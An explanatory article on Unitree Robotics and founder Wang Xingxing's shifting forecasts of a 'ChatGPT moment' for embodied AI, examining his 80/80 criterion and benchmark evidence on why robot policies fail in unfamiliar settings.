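# Unitree's self-evolving humanoid AI and Wang Xingxing's 2027 forecast for embodied AI

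## What are Unitree and embodied AI?

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. On 22 October 2026 Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree Robotics, told a conference in Hangzhou that embodied AI would very likely pass its "ChatGPT moment" within one to two years, or two to three. The near end of that range falls in 2027. He pointed to the release of GPT-6, a general-purpose model from the American company OpenAI, and said almost everyone, himself included, still took AI too lightly, according to Jiemian's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026).

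Wang uses "ChatGPT moment" to mean the point at which a robot, told in words what to do, completes about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. Unitree organised the event, which combined a World Physical AI Conference with a gathering of its business partners. Wang also said there that the company had begun early internal research on robots that improve themselves (Hu, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*).

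### From robot dogs to humanoids

Wang, born in 1990, had already built a crude walking robot for 200 yuan when he started on a four-legged one as a master's student at Shanghai University. The best-known legged robots of the time, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, used hydraulics, in which pressurised fluid drives the joints. Hydraulics are strong but expensive and hard to maintain. Wang used electric motors instead. The finished robot, XDog, cost him between 10,000 and 20,000 yuan (at most about $3,000) and won him an 80,000-yuan prize, according to *Unitree Going Public* (2026), a newsletter's history of the company. He left the drone maker DJI after barely two months there and founded Unitree in Hangzhou in August 2016 with 2 million yuan from an investor.

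The company released its first commercial four-legged robot, the Laikago, in 2017 and followed it with several cheaper ones. By 2025 it had sold more than 33,000. *Unitree Going Public* gives it roughly 70% of the world market. That figure may be too high or out of date, because China's industry ministry attributes nearly 70% of sales in the first half of 2026 to all Chinese makers combined, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026).

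Unitree introduced humanoids in 2023. This was quick because it could reuse the motors, gearboxes and control software from its four-legged robots. Fewer than ten people developed the H1 in about six months. The robot stands about 1.8 metres tall, weighs 47 kilograms and has 23 degrees of freedom, the number of separate ways its joints can move. Unitree shipped five H1s that year at an average price of 593,400 yuan.

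The G1 followed in May 2024 and made Unitree a mass producer. It is the size of a child, at 1.3 metres and 35 kilograms, and runs for about two hours on a battery. Its starting price was 99,000 yuan (about $15,000), and Unitree had built some 11,000 by May 2026. The H2, introduced in October 2025 with demonstrations of ballet and martial arts, returned to adult size. It weighs about 70 kilograms and has 31 degrees of freedom and a face modelled on a human one.

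### The listing and the business

Unitree listed on 19 August 2026 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It issued 40.45 million shares at 150.80 yuan and raised about 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million). Liu and Zhang (2026) reported in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* that the shares closed their first day 460% higher, which valued the company at 341.77 billion yuan ($50.68 billion). That valuation was about 200 times its 2025 revenue.

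The shares began to fall the next day from their first-day close of 845 yuan, and reached a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October, according to *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan amid China's robotics* (Zhang, 2026). Much of this fall was ordinary for a new Chinese stock. Dong and Ren (2026), in *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元*, compared fifteen companies that had listed in August and found that the shares of all fifteen had fallen by their twentieth trading day, most by 20% to 40%. Unitree's loss of 44% was the second largest. Wang's own holding was worth as much as 139 billion yuan at the first day's peak and about 65 billion by 18 September. A great deal of his money depends on how investors judge the prospects of embodied AI, and his forecasts should be read with that in mind.

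The share price has since recovered most of its losses. At midday on 1 December it stood at 747.12 yuan, even after falling nearly 8% that morning. Lin (2026), in *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*, reported one explanation for the drop, which was that China had announced export controls the day before on some items related to legged robots.

The business behind the share price is real but still small. Revenue reached nearly 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million) in 2025, and humanoids brought in more than half of it for the first time. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids that year, up from 412 in 2024, and Xinhua puts its share of the world market at 32.4%, the largest of any company. In the first half of 2026, revenue was about 1.15 billion yuan, 48.54% more than a year earlier.

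Unitree has already lost that lead. The market research firms IDC and SAG both found that its Chinese rival Agibot shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026, as Hu noted. In the third quarter Unitree's revenue rose by 70% to 665 million yuan, but its net profit fell by 17% to 113 million. Research spending was three and a half times that of a year earlier, which the company attributed mainly to AI models, the computing power to train them and a larger research team. Wang had said in August that AI models took more of Unitree's money and staff than anything else. Customers use its robots mostly for commercial performances and research, and not yet for production at scale, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026).

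### What embodied AI means

Unitree and the American chip maker Nvidia also call embodied AI "physical AI". *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown University study, includes drones, self-driving cars and mobile factory robots in the category, as well as humanoids. It adopts a definition by two Chinese researchers, Lu Cewu and Wang He, of embodied AI as a system that gathers information, makes decisions and acts through the interaction between its body and its surroundings. A chatbot, by contrast, works from other people's descriptions of the world. Many Chinese scientists regard embodiment as a route to machines with the full range of human mental abilities.

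The Chinese government has made embodied AI part of its industrial policy. "Embodied intelligence" first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists it among the industries of the future. China now has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots. Over 97% of the roughly 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 were Chinese, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

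To see what the field's common technical terms mean, suppose someone asks a robot to take a mug from the living-room table and put it in the kitchen sink. Cameras supply pictures of the table, and sensors in the joints measure where the arms and legs are. The *policy* is the program or neural network that turns the latest pictures and joint positions into a command for each motor, many times a second. Some policies cover a single skill, such as walking to the table.

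A *foundation model*, such as GPT-6, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Such a model can identify the mug in a photograph and work out that a dirty one belongs in the sink, but that knowledge doesn't determine how far a particular robot's fingers must close. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is meant to connect this kind of knowledge to movement. It is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the mug in the sink") and outputs robot movements.

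A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. It might predict that the mug will tip over if the fingers push against its rim, and slide if they push lower down. Software can use these predictions to compare possible movements before the robot makes one.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. A developer might award points when the hand closes around the mug and more when the mug reaches the sink, and deduct points for a spill. Early in training nearly every attempt fails, and thousands of failures would damage the mugs and the robot. Developers therefore run most attempts in *simulation*, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings that imitates real physics. They can run many copies of the simulation at once.

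*Generalisation* means succeeding with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that has practised on white mugs in one kitchen generalises if it can also clear away a glass teacup in a stranger's flat. Wang's definition of the ChatGPT moment is mainly about generalisation, because it involves unfamiliar settings.

### Why a robot that can do a backflip may not be able to tidy a room

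Unitree became famous for its robots' performances. Its humanoids danced beside people at the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, Chinese state television's new-year show, and did backflips and leapt over platforms at the 2026 gala. But the day after the listing, Wang told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that Unitree's robots were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*).

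Both can be true because the two kinds of skill have little in common. A stage routine is rehearsed, and its designers know every step beforehand. One common method starts with a recording of a human performer. Engineers then use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy that reproduces the recording on the robot, scoring it on how closely the robot follows the original movements. This is hard because the policy has to keep a heavy machine balanced and correct a bad landing within a fraction of a second. But almost all the information it needs comes from sensors inside the robot, which measure joint angles and the tilt of the trunk. The goal is the same in every performance, and the robot can do the whole routine without identifying any objects around it.

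Nobody can script in advance every movement a robot needs to tidy a room. A mug on the table may be empty, or it may be half full and belong to someone who is coming back for it, and its handle may face the wall. The robot has to identify what is out of place, decide where each thing goes, and grip objects it has never handled without breaking or dropping them. Each object it moves also changes the scene for the next.

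Handling objects also leaves less room for error than acrobatics. A robot can land a backflip ten centimetres from its mark and still succeed, but a hand that arrives two centimetres off knocks the mug over. Wang says the trouble is in "the last few centimeters or millimeters" of a movement.

Athletic display and useful skill are not entirely separate. Dong and Ren reported that on 7 September 2026 Unitree showed humanoids fighting each other without human control, while a world model drove their movements in real time. A fight has no fixed script, since each robot must respond to the other. But each robot deals with only one kind of object, its opponent, and doesn't need to handle it gently.

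Results from ordinary rooms are a better guide to household work, and some are good. Researchers at Apple installed HALO, a control system, on a Unitree G1 and tested it in six real settings that they had not scanned or mapped. The robot succeeded in an average of 91% of 360 trials, according to Hu (2026), in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元*. This is strong evidence that a humanoid can work in a place it has no map of. But each trial consisted of a single task, and tidying a room takes many in a row. If a job required ten such tasks, each with a 91% chance of success and no second attempts, the robot would complete all ten only about 39% of the time. A robot that could detect its own failures and try again would do better.

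## What did Wang Xingxing predict, and how has his forecast changed?

Wang made two forecasts on 22 October 2026 at Unitree's conference in Hangzhou. In his keynote, he said he could already see signs of AI breaking through in the physical world, and that the breakthrough would very likely come within one to two years, or two to three, according to 东方财富网's *宇树王兴兴：已看到物理AI被击穿的苗头 最快1到2年后发生* (2026). When the state broadcaster CCTV asked him the same day when physical AI would have its ChatGPT moment, he said it could come next year if progress was fast, perhaps the year after if it was slow, and in about five years at the latest, according to CCTV's *王兴兴接受央视采访* (2026).

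### Which wording supports "2027"?

The interview supports the 2027 forecast better than the keynote does. Its "next year" covers all of 2027, whereas one year from the keynote is 22 October 2027, when only ten weeks of the year remain. The two ranges differ more in their latest dates, which are October 2029 for the keynote and about 2031 for the interview.

It is therefore fair to summarize Wang's forecast as "as early as 2027" rather than "in 2027", because both times he gave that date as his fastest case. He called the keynote's whole range very likely, but gave no probability for 2027 itself. Some headlines dropped the qualification. The business news outlet Yicai headlined its report on the interview *王兴兴预测物理AI明年迎拐点* (2026), or "Wang Xingxing predicts physical AI will reach its turning point next year", though the article gave the full range.

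The event Wang predicted is also less clear in the keynote than in the interview, where CCTV's question named the ChatGPT moment. In the keynote, he said AI models would *jichuan*, or pierce right through, the problems of physical AI. 极客公园's *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026) treats this as a forecast of the ChatGPT moment, which is the natural reading, since Wang went on to discuss the obstacles to it. But another Yicai article, *王兴兴十天两次谈“尽可能相信AI”，宇树加速补具身“大脑”* (2026), reports a much weaker version, in which the companies that make large models will pay more attention to robots, and within the same one to two or two to three years people will see "more progress". More progress is close to certain, and it could happen without any robot coming near the 80/80 criterion.

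Wang also expressed a more specific hope, that a Unitree robot would tidy a room on command in a house it had never seen. 极客公园 quotes him as saying this might be possible next year, if things went fast. 36Kr's *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026) gives the target as the end of 2026 or 2027. A robot could do this and still be far from the ChatGPT moment, since tidying is one of many jobs people might ask it to do.

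In the same speech, Wang said that a technology usually takes five to ten years to go from breakthrough to widespread use, and he did not expect a breakthrough to change most people's lives at once. He gave the example of the internet between the dot-com bubble of about 2000 and the spread of online shopping around 2010. By that estimate, a ChatGPT moment in 2027 would lead to widespread use between 2032 and 2037.

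### The 80/80 criterion

In 2023, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, compared ChatGPT with Apple's phone and spoke of an "iPhone moment." "ChatGPT moment" followed as a phrase for the next such leap, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). ChatGPT's own moment has a clear date because OpenAI released it to the public in late 2022. A moment defined by how well robots perform would be harder to date, since robots may approach that level gradually and different companies may announce it at different times.

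Under Wang's first test, which he described to reporters in August 2025, the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics would arrive when a humanoid could follow its owner's instructions to carry a bottle of water to a particular person in a large group, in an unfamiliar place. Liu and Qiao (2025) reported this test in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*. Anyone could judge whether a robot had passed, but a company could also train a robot only for that errand.

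By November he had switched to percentages. At the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, he asked for a robot that could carry out about 80% of the tasks people gave it, in speech or writing, in an unfamiliar real setting, according to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025). The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* adds that, at the same forum, he said the robot had to do this in 80% of unfamiliar settings, without prior training in them. A month later, Wang explained that robots did not need to succeed every time, because reaching both thresholds would show that they were general-purpose, according to 纯钧's *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来* (2025).

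He has kept the two numbers since then but has not always given them the same meaning. In his speech in Beijing on 20 August 2026, transcribed in 网易智能's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻"* (2026), Wang first described a robot that could go into any unfamiliar setting or home and complete about 80% of tasks. A few sentences later, he said it should complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. English-language readers may know only the first definition, which appeared in a Reuters story carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, as *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026).

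The difference is large. Suppose that there are 100 unfamiliar settings and that people ask for the same 100 tasks in each, which makes 10,000 combinations of setting and task. A robot that completes 80 tasks in every setting succeeds in 8,000 of them, or 80%. If it has to complete 80 tasks in only 80 of the settings, it needs just

80 × 80 = 6,400 combinations, or 64%.

A robot that only just met the 80/80 criterion could fail at everything in 20 out of 100 settings, and at more than one in three requests overall. Wang also says "about" 80%. If 75% counted as about 80% for both thresholds, the minimum overall success rate would fall from 64% to 56%.

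Several other choices would change the result at least as much, and the criterion leaves all of them open:

- **The settings.** A hundred newly built flats in Hangzhou would be unfamiliar to a robot, but they would resemble each other far more than a flat, a hotel kitchen and a repair shop do.
- **The size of a task.** "Put the mug in the sink" and "tidy the room" could each count as one task. A robot with an 80% chance at each of ten steps would finish the whole job only about 11% of the time.
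- **The number of attempts.** A robot that succeeds on 55% of first attempts reaches 80% if it may try once more, provided that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first.
- **The time.** Wang said in August that Unitree's robot was still slow at tidying a meeting room, a job that his team had divided into seven or eight tasks. A robot that took an hour to clear a table would satisfy the criterion as he words it.
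- **The pattern of failure.** 纯钧 describes the second threshold as an 80% success rate. That could mean a robot that always manages 80 tasks and never the other 20, or one that fails at any task one time in five. An owner could plan around the robot that always fails at the same tasks, but would have to watch the other one constantly.

The criterion also sets no limit on human help or breakages. A robot that completed 80% of its tasks with an operator correcting it remotely would not be general-purpose in any useful sense.

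The criterion is still useful because it is more precise than most talk of a breakthrough, and someone could turn it into a test by fixing the details beforehand. For example, the organisers might choose 50 homes that the developer had never entered and have outsiders set 20 everyday tasks for each. The robot would get one attempt at each task, with a time limit and no remote operator. It would pass if it completed at least 16 tasks in at least 40 of the homes, so it would need at least 640 successes in 1,000 trials. Apple's HALO trials covered only six settings, which is too few to show how a robot would do in 80% of unfamiliar places.

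The criterion isn't specific to Unitree either, so Wang's forecast would be right even if a competitor's robot met it first, in 2027. In November 2025 he said that whoever met it first would lead the world in embodied AI.

### The forecasts since 2025

Wang has given a time range for the ChatGPT moment at least eight times in fifteen months. Reports of the earliest, from August 2025, conflict. Liu and Qiao put it at one to five years, while zhangxinyue (2025), in *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*, gave three to five years in the headline and one to three in the text. According to a later summary in The Paper's *宇树科技王兴兴：过去犯的最大的错是不够相信AI* (2026), Wang had said one to two or two to three years if things went smoothly, and three to five at the slowest, so each report gave a different part of the range.

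The table also includes two statements that could be mistaken for forecasts of the ChatGPT moment. At the Hongqiao forum, Wang spoke only conditionally, about what would follow "if someone can achieve this goal next year or the year after". In February 2026, according to TechNode, he said that large-scale commercial adoption was three to five years away, and ten at most, but he expects adoption to come after the ChatGPT moment.

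Between April and July 2026, Wang settled on a forecast of two to three years for embodied AI's "ChatGPT moment". CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) reported this forecast in April, together with the 80/80 criterion. He repeated it in July at a forum in Xi'an, where he described the moment more loosely as robots going straight to work in most unfamiliar settings (任, 2026, *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来*).

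| Date and occasion | What Wang said | Fastest case | Slowest case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, World Robot Conference, Beijing | One to two or two to three years if things go smoothly, three to five at the slowest | August 2026 | August 2030 | The Paper |
| 5 November 2025, Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | Whoever meets the criterion "next year or the year after" will lead the world | No forecast | No forecast | City News Service |
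| December 2025, CCTV interview | Within one or two years | December 2026 | December 2027 | 纯钧 |
| February 2026 | Large-scale commercial adoption in three to five years, ten at most | 2029 (adoption) | 2036 (adoption) | TechNode |
| 2 April 2026 | Within two to three years | April 2028 | April 2029 | CGTN |
| 22 July 2026, forum in Xi'an | Within two or three years | July 2028 | July 2029 | 任 |
| 20 August 2026, World Robot Conference, Beijing | Two to three years if fast, five or even ten if slow | August 2028 | August 2036 | 网易智能 |
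| 12 October 2026, China International Industry Fair, Shanghai | Possibly within a year or two | October 2027 | None given | China Daily |
| 22 October 2026, keynote, Hangzhou | One to two years, or two to three | October 2027 | October 2029 | 东方财富网 |
| 22 October 2026, CCTV interview, Hangzhou | Next year if fast, perhaps the year after if slow, about five years at the latest | 2027 | About 2031 | CCTV |

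The dates in the two middle columns come from adding Wang's numbers to the day he spoke, so they make his forecasts look more exact than he probably intended. For ranges that begin with "within", the fastest case uses the smaller number, although the wording would allow an earlier date.

Wang's October 2026 forecast is less new than the headlines made it seem. In December 2025 he told CCTV to expect the moment within one or two years, which meant by the end of 2027. He moved the date later during the first eight months of 2026, then returned to roughly the original date in October.

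Between 20 August and 22 October, Wang's fastest case came forward by about a year, while his slowest came forward by about five years in the interview and seven in the keynote. In August he still allowed that the problem might not be solved until the mid-2030s, but by October he had almost stopped allowing for that. The August forecast may have been the exception. He gave it the day after Unitree's listing, and The Next Web remarked that chief executives do not usually lower expectations at such a time.

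The fastest case in Wang's August 2025 forecast has already failed. A year later, he was still describing the ChatGPT moment as something the industry was moving towards. The forecast could still come true because its slowest case runs to 2030, so the fastest case commits him to little. If 2027 passes without a breakthrough, both of his 22 October forecasts will still be open, but his December 2025 forecast will have failed, since the report of it gives no slower case.

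### Why he shortened the range

Wang's main reason was GPT-6. He said at the Shanghai industry fair on 12 October that Unitree had tried the model on various robots with very good results. He told the Hangzhou audience that it had controlled a robot that placed stones on a Go board and painted, without training for either task. He thinks large models have now more or less solved planning and navigation for robots.

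Wang said in Shanghai that OpenAI would release GPT-7 in 2027 and that it might bring a breakthrough in embodied AI. He also thought leading AI companies might have models that largely improve themselves this year or next (胡, 2026, *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*). His near-term forecast for robots therefore depends partly on when OpenAI releases GPT-7 and on whether it improves the skills that robots still lack.

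The argument is weakest on those skills. In August Wang said the biggest obstacle was the model-to-robot mismatch, the difference between what a model sees or commands and what the robot's sensors and motors do. In October he named the same obstacle and said robots were still less successful at picking up objects they had never seen. He said sensor and motor errors could be solved quickly, but he supported the shorter range mainly with the speed of AI progress in general and gave no measurements showing that the mismatch had shrunk since August.

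The general argument has some force, because planning was a real part of the problem and a model that nobody had trained for those tasks handled much of it. Anyone surprised by this has reason to revise their forecast. Wang's other examples of rapid progress are less relevant. He cited AI solving mathematical problems worthy of a Fields Medal, reverse-engineering software and upending film production. All of these involve digital material, and Wang had explained in August why success there might not carry over to robots. A language model receives inputs and produces outputs without loss, he said, whereas a robot adds some error every time it senses or moves.

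His second reason was personal. In Shanghai he said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough". In his keynote ten days later, titled "Believe, believe in AI as much as possible", he said that perhaps only a few thousand people in the world understood what the most advanced models could do. According to 36Kr, he also recalled recommending AI shares to colleagues four or five years earlier, and said some employees' wealth might have grown tenfold or more if they had believed in AI as he urged.

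The fastest case Wang gave in August 2025 for the ChatGPT moment in robotics was too early. He regrets repeatedly underestimating AI as a whole, which is a good reason to bring forward forecasts about AI. But the lesson he draws from chatbots and share prices would not have improved his robot forecast.

In the same answer in Shanghai, Wang said that robots needed better generalisation and greater efficiency before companies could use them on a large scale, and that the industry would very likely solve both problems "in the next few years". The 80/80 criterion mostly measures generalisation, so "the next few years" is a looser forecast than one or two years.

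Wang spoke about the subject again on 17 November at a summit of business leaders in Shenzhen, part of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings. According to *直击APEC|王兴兴：人形机器人已经临近技术突破临界点* (成, 金 and 孙, 2026), he said humanoids were close to the tipping point but generalisation was still the biggest bottleneck. He discussed what manufacturers would have to prepare for if the breakthrough came in 2027, and gave no new date.

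## Why do robots fail at unfamiliar tasks?

Robots fail at unfamiliar tasks mainly because their models learn particular tasks in particular places, and little of that learning carries over. In his August 2026 speech in Beijing, transcribed by 网易智能, Wang said that a model with enough data from one fixed setting can succeed nearly 100% of the time, but that its success rate drops severely once the object or the surroundings change a little. He blames the model-to-robot mismatch, which ruins the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement. Recent tests confirm the pattern but suggest that the mismatch explains only part of it.

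### How far do success rates fall?

In September and October 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, on real robots at 124 sites such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator made up a task using objects already there, and two of the models attempted it in turn on the same robot. Across 5,699 comparisons, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, from picking things up to handling cloth.

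The researchers also tested the VLAs in familiar conditions. They trained each one on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site while a person steered the robot through the task. The best model on each of three robots then completed 82%, 84% and 94% of its 125 trials. These rates are close to what Wang said about fixed settings, though only for the best models. One of the other models opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder.

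The fall from 94% to 13% overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the operators set some very hard tasks. On tasks they rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, the systems succeeded 30.7% of the time. After training on site, the five VLAs averaged 48% on one robot arm and 59% on another. By that rough comparison, unfamiliarity cuts success by a third to a half. But even the success rate on easy tasks is less than half the 80/80 criterion's 64% minimum.

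Unitree's G1 did worst. None of the VLAs completed any of its five tasks, even after 100 demonstrations of each. The robot itself is probably not the cause, because another team's model completed 70% of 30 trials on a real G1 after 50 demonstrations per task in *LocoManiLab* (Dewei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by Wang Xingxing. Its three tasks were opening a fridge, carrying a cup and handling boxes on a conveyor.

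The same study tested generalisation more systematically by having twelve models control a simulated G1 in household tasks. The best model completed 80.2% of 2,000 trials on tasks from its training. It completed 25.2% of 1,230 trials on new tasks in familiar rooms. When both the task and the room were new, no model succeeded in more than 17 of 110 trials (15.5%).

Success rates fell less when only the scene's appearance changed. The researchers altered the lighting, textures and camera and added clutter, but kept the tasks the same. One leading model's success rate fell only from 90.1% to 83.0% on tasks that need a single skill, but from 65.7% to 42.5% on tasks with several stages.

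*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper fall when only the scene changed. It tested 30 models on a simulated pair of arms, first in plain scenes and then with random backgrounds, random lighting and up to 25 pieces of clutter. The model with the highest score in plain scenes fell from 22 points out of 100 to less than 2, and the best score in the random scenes was about 7. The models could barely do the tasks in plain scenes, which may be why their scores fell so much when the scene changed. The ranking dates from July and leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which was added in September, according to 雷锋网's *对话西湖大学于开丞* (2026).

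### What goes wrong in the last centimetres?

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug eight centimetres wide with a gripper that opens to ten centimetres. If the gripper is centred, it has one centimetre to spare on each side.

1. **Camera estimate.** Someone has knocked the camera slightly out of place, so the robot's estimate of the mug's position is 6 millimetres off.
2. **Planned motion.** The model outputs a sensible path to the estimated position, which is 6 millimetres from the real one.
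3. **Motor error.** The shoulder joint stops half a degree short. At the end of a 60-centimetre arm, that moves the hand about 5 millimetres.
4. **Contact.** If both errors point the same way, the hand is 11 millimetres off. One finger hits the mug and pushes it, and by now the hand may be hiding the mug from the camera.
5. **Slip.** Even if the fingers close around the mug, they may grip too loosely for its weight or its wet surface. A robot with no sense of touch may not detect the slip until the mug is falling.
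6. **Correction.** A person would feel the contact, stop and shift their hand. The robot's policy has to do something equivalent within a fraction of a second.

The mismatch between model and robot arises at the first step, through the camera, and at the third, through the motor. According to 凤凰网科技's *王兴兴谈物理AI最大瓶颈* (2026), Wang said on 5 November 2026 that the mismatch caused the most problems in contact tasks, such as grasping and assembly, and that it might be solved within one to two years. Wang uses "alignment" to mean matching the model to the robot, not to human values.

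The sixth step can make up for the earlier errors. If a camera can see both the hand and the mug, the policy can steer by the gap between them, so errors of a few millimetres in their estimated positions no longer matter much. Many models do this badly. Chen and colleagues watched models fail to line up a key and then try to insert it anyway. Many policies also produce movements in short batches and carry out several before they use a new camera image, so they can't react to anything that happens in between.

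Robots often fail in the last few centimetres of a task, but many attempts fail earlier. When Nguyen and colleagues tested robots on closing a laptop lid, one model nearly closed it in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Another nearly closed it every time and closed it fully in 17. A third touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 attempts, but got it halfway down only once. Failures also came much earlier on the hardest tasks at unfamiliar sites, where the systems achieved on average only 3.5% of what the task required.

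### Is physical error the main cause?

Wang is right that robots have to cope with physical error and language models don't. But if that error were the main reason robots fail, a person controlling the same robot should fail often too.

Chen and colleagues gave ten models 18 tasks on real two-armed robots, including hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. The best model succeeded in 12.8% of 180 trials. Experienced human operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time. The motors were evidently accurate enough for someone who could correct their errors. It is less clear whether the cameras were good enough, because the operators may have watched the robots directly.

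Simulation removes more of the physical error, since a simulated robot has no worn gears and its cameras don't get bumped. The best model still averaged only 8.8% on the simulated tasks, against 76% for human operators. The simulated G1's success rate fell from 80.2% on familiar tasks to 25.2% on new ones. Its body and control software were the same for both, so the mismatch cannot by itself explain the drop.

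A more likely explanation combines physical error with narrow learning. A model trained in one place can learn corrections that suit the objects, camera angles and surfaces there. In a new place, the robot's errors are about as large as before, but the model hasn't learned the right corrections. If so, better sensors and motors would help with the last few centimetres but would not be enough for a robot to meet the 80/80 criterion.

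### How do small errors add up?

Most useful jobs consist of many steps. Suppose that clearing a table takes 20, that all of them must succeed, and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds

0.99²⁰ = 0.82, or 82% of the time.

A robot with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. To finish the job 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 98.9% of steps.

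Retrying changes this a great deal. If a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the robot recovers from a share *r* of its failures, the chance of getting past that step is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often models controlling a cheap robot arm recovered from their own failures without help. π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, recovered 30.77% of the time, and SmolVLA, a smaller model, 3.23%. The table applies those rates to the 20-step job. Its last column assumes that the robot always gets a second attempt, with the same chance of success as the first.

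| Success rate of each step | No recovery | SmolVLA's recovery rate | π0.5's recovery rate | One full second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 13% | 24% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 37% | 49% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 82% | 87% | 99.8% |

A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps and can retry each failed step once does as well as one that succeeds at 99% without retries. Teaching robots to recover from mistakes may therefore be an easier way to make them reliable than eliminating the mistakes.

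Real second attempts often go worse than the last column assumes. The robot first has to detect that it has failed, and its first attempt may have knocked the mug off the table. A consistent error, such as a camera that is always 6 millimetres out, will probably make the second attempt miss in the same way as the first. Retrying is easier in software, because a coding agent that makes a mistake can usually go back to a saved copy.

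Errors can also grow within a single step. A small deviation puts the arm in a position slightly different from any in its training data. The model's next command is then more likely to be wrong, so the arm drifts further. The winners of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-task contest, gave one reason for this in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). Their training data contained only successful demonstrations, so the model had no examples of how to recover. Developers can add recordings of recoveries to the data, or build a separate component to bring the robot back on course, as *VLA-Corrector* (2026) explains.

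*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found in its experiments that drift had a large effect on how often a policy should use a new camera image, but only when the policy had learned from as few as 100 demonstrations.

Robots can also learn to recover through trial and error, because they make mistakes as they practise and can learn from them. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared models trained only on demonstrations with models also trained by reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar conditions, successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 25 at picking up a carrot from a moving conveyor, and from 9 to 16 out of 20 at placing a shuttlecock. When the shuttlecock was in unfamiliar positions, the demonstration-only model failed all ten times, while the model with reinforcement learning succeeded seven times. These gains are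 large, though they come from small samples of two short tasks.

### Why is there so little robot data?

Language models learned from text that was already on the internet. Robot models need recordings that pair what a robot senses with how it moves, and companies have to make most of these themselves, usually by having a person steer a robot through the same task again and again.

In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset amounted to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT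 would be 100,000 years away.

Robots may need far less data than Goldberg's figure, which measures how much language models used. A VLA usually starts from a model that has already learned about mugs and sinks from text and pictures, so it needs robot data only for the rest. Data collection is also speeding up. In March 2026, Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese company Ace Robotics, estimated that the industry had around 100,000 hours of data and said his company planned to reach 10 million hours by 2027 with the help of world models and simulation, according to CnTechPost's *SenseTime co-founder predicts robot 'ChatGPT moment' still 2 years away* (2026). Ten million hours is about 1,140 years, or roughly 1% of Goldberg's figure.

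Human video is the largest existing source of data. Goldberg estimated that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry or stacking cups. But he thinks it is extremely difficult to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, and video doesn't record how hard the fingers press. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also stresses the importance of touch. Wang Xingxing told the Beijing conference that a model should first learn from a huge quantity of other data, including internet data, and then from a smaller amount recorded on real robots, which would match it to the physical world.

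Simulation can produce data without a robot. Goldberg accepts that it works well for flying, walking and backflips, which helps explain why Unitree's robots are much better at acrobatics than at housework. He thinks it is unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

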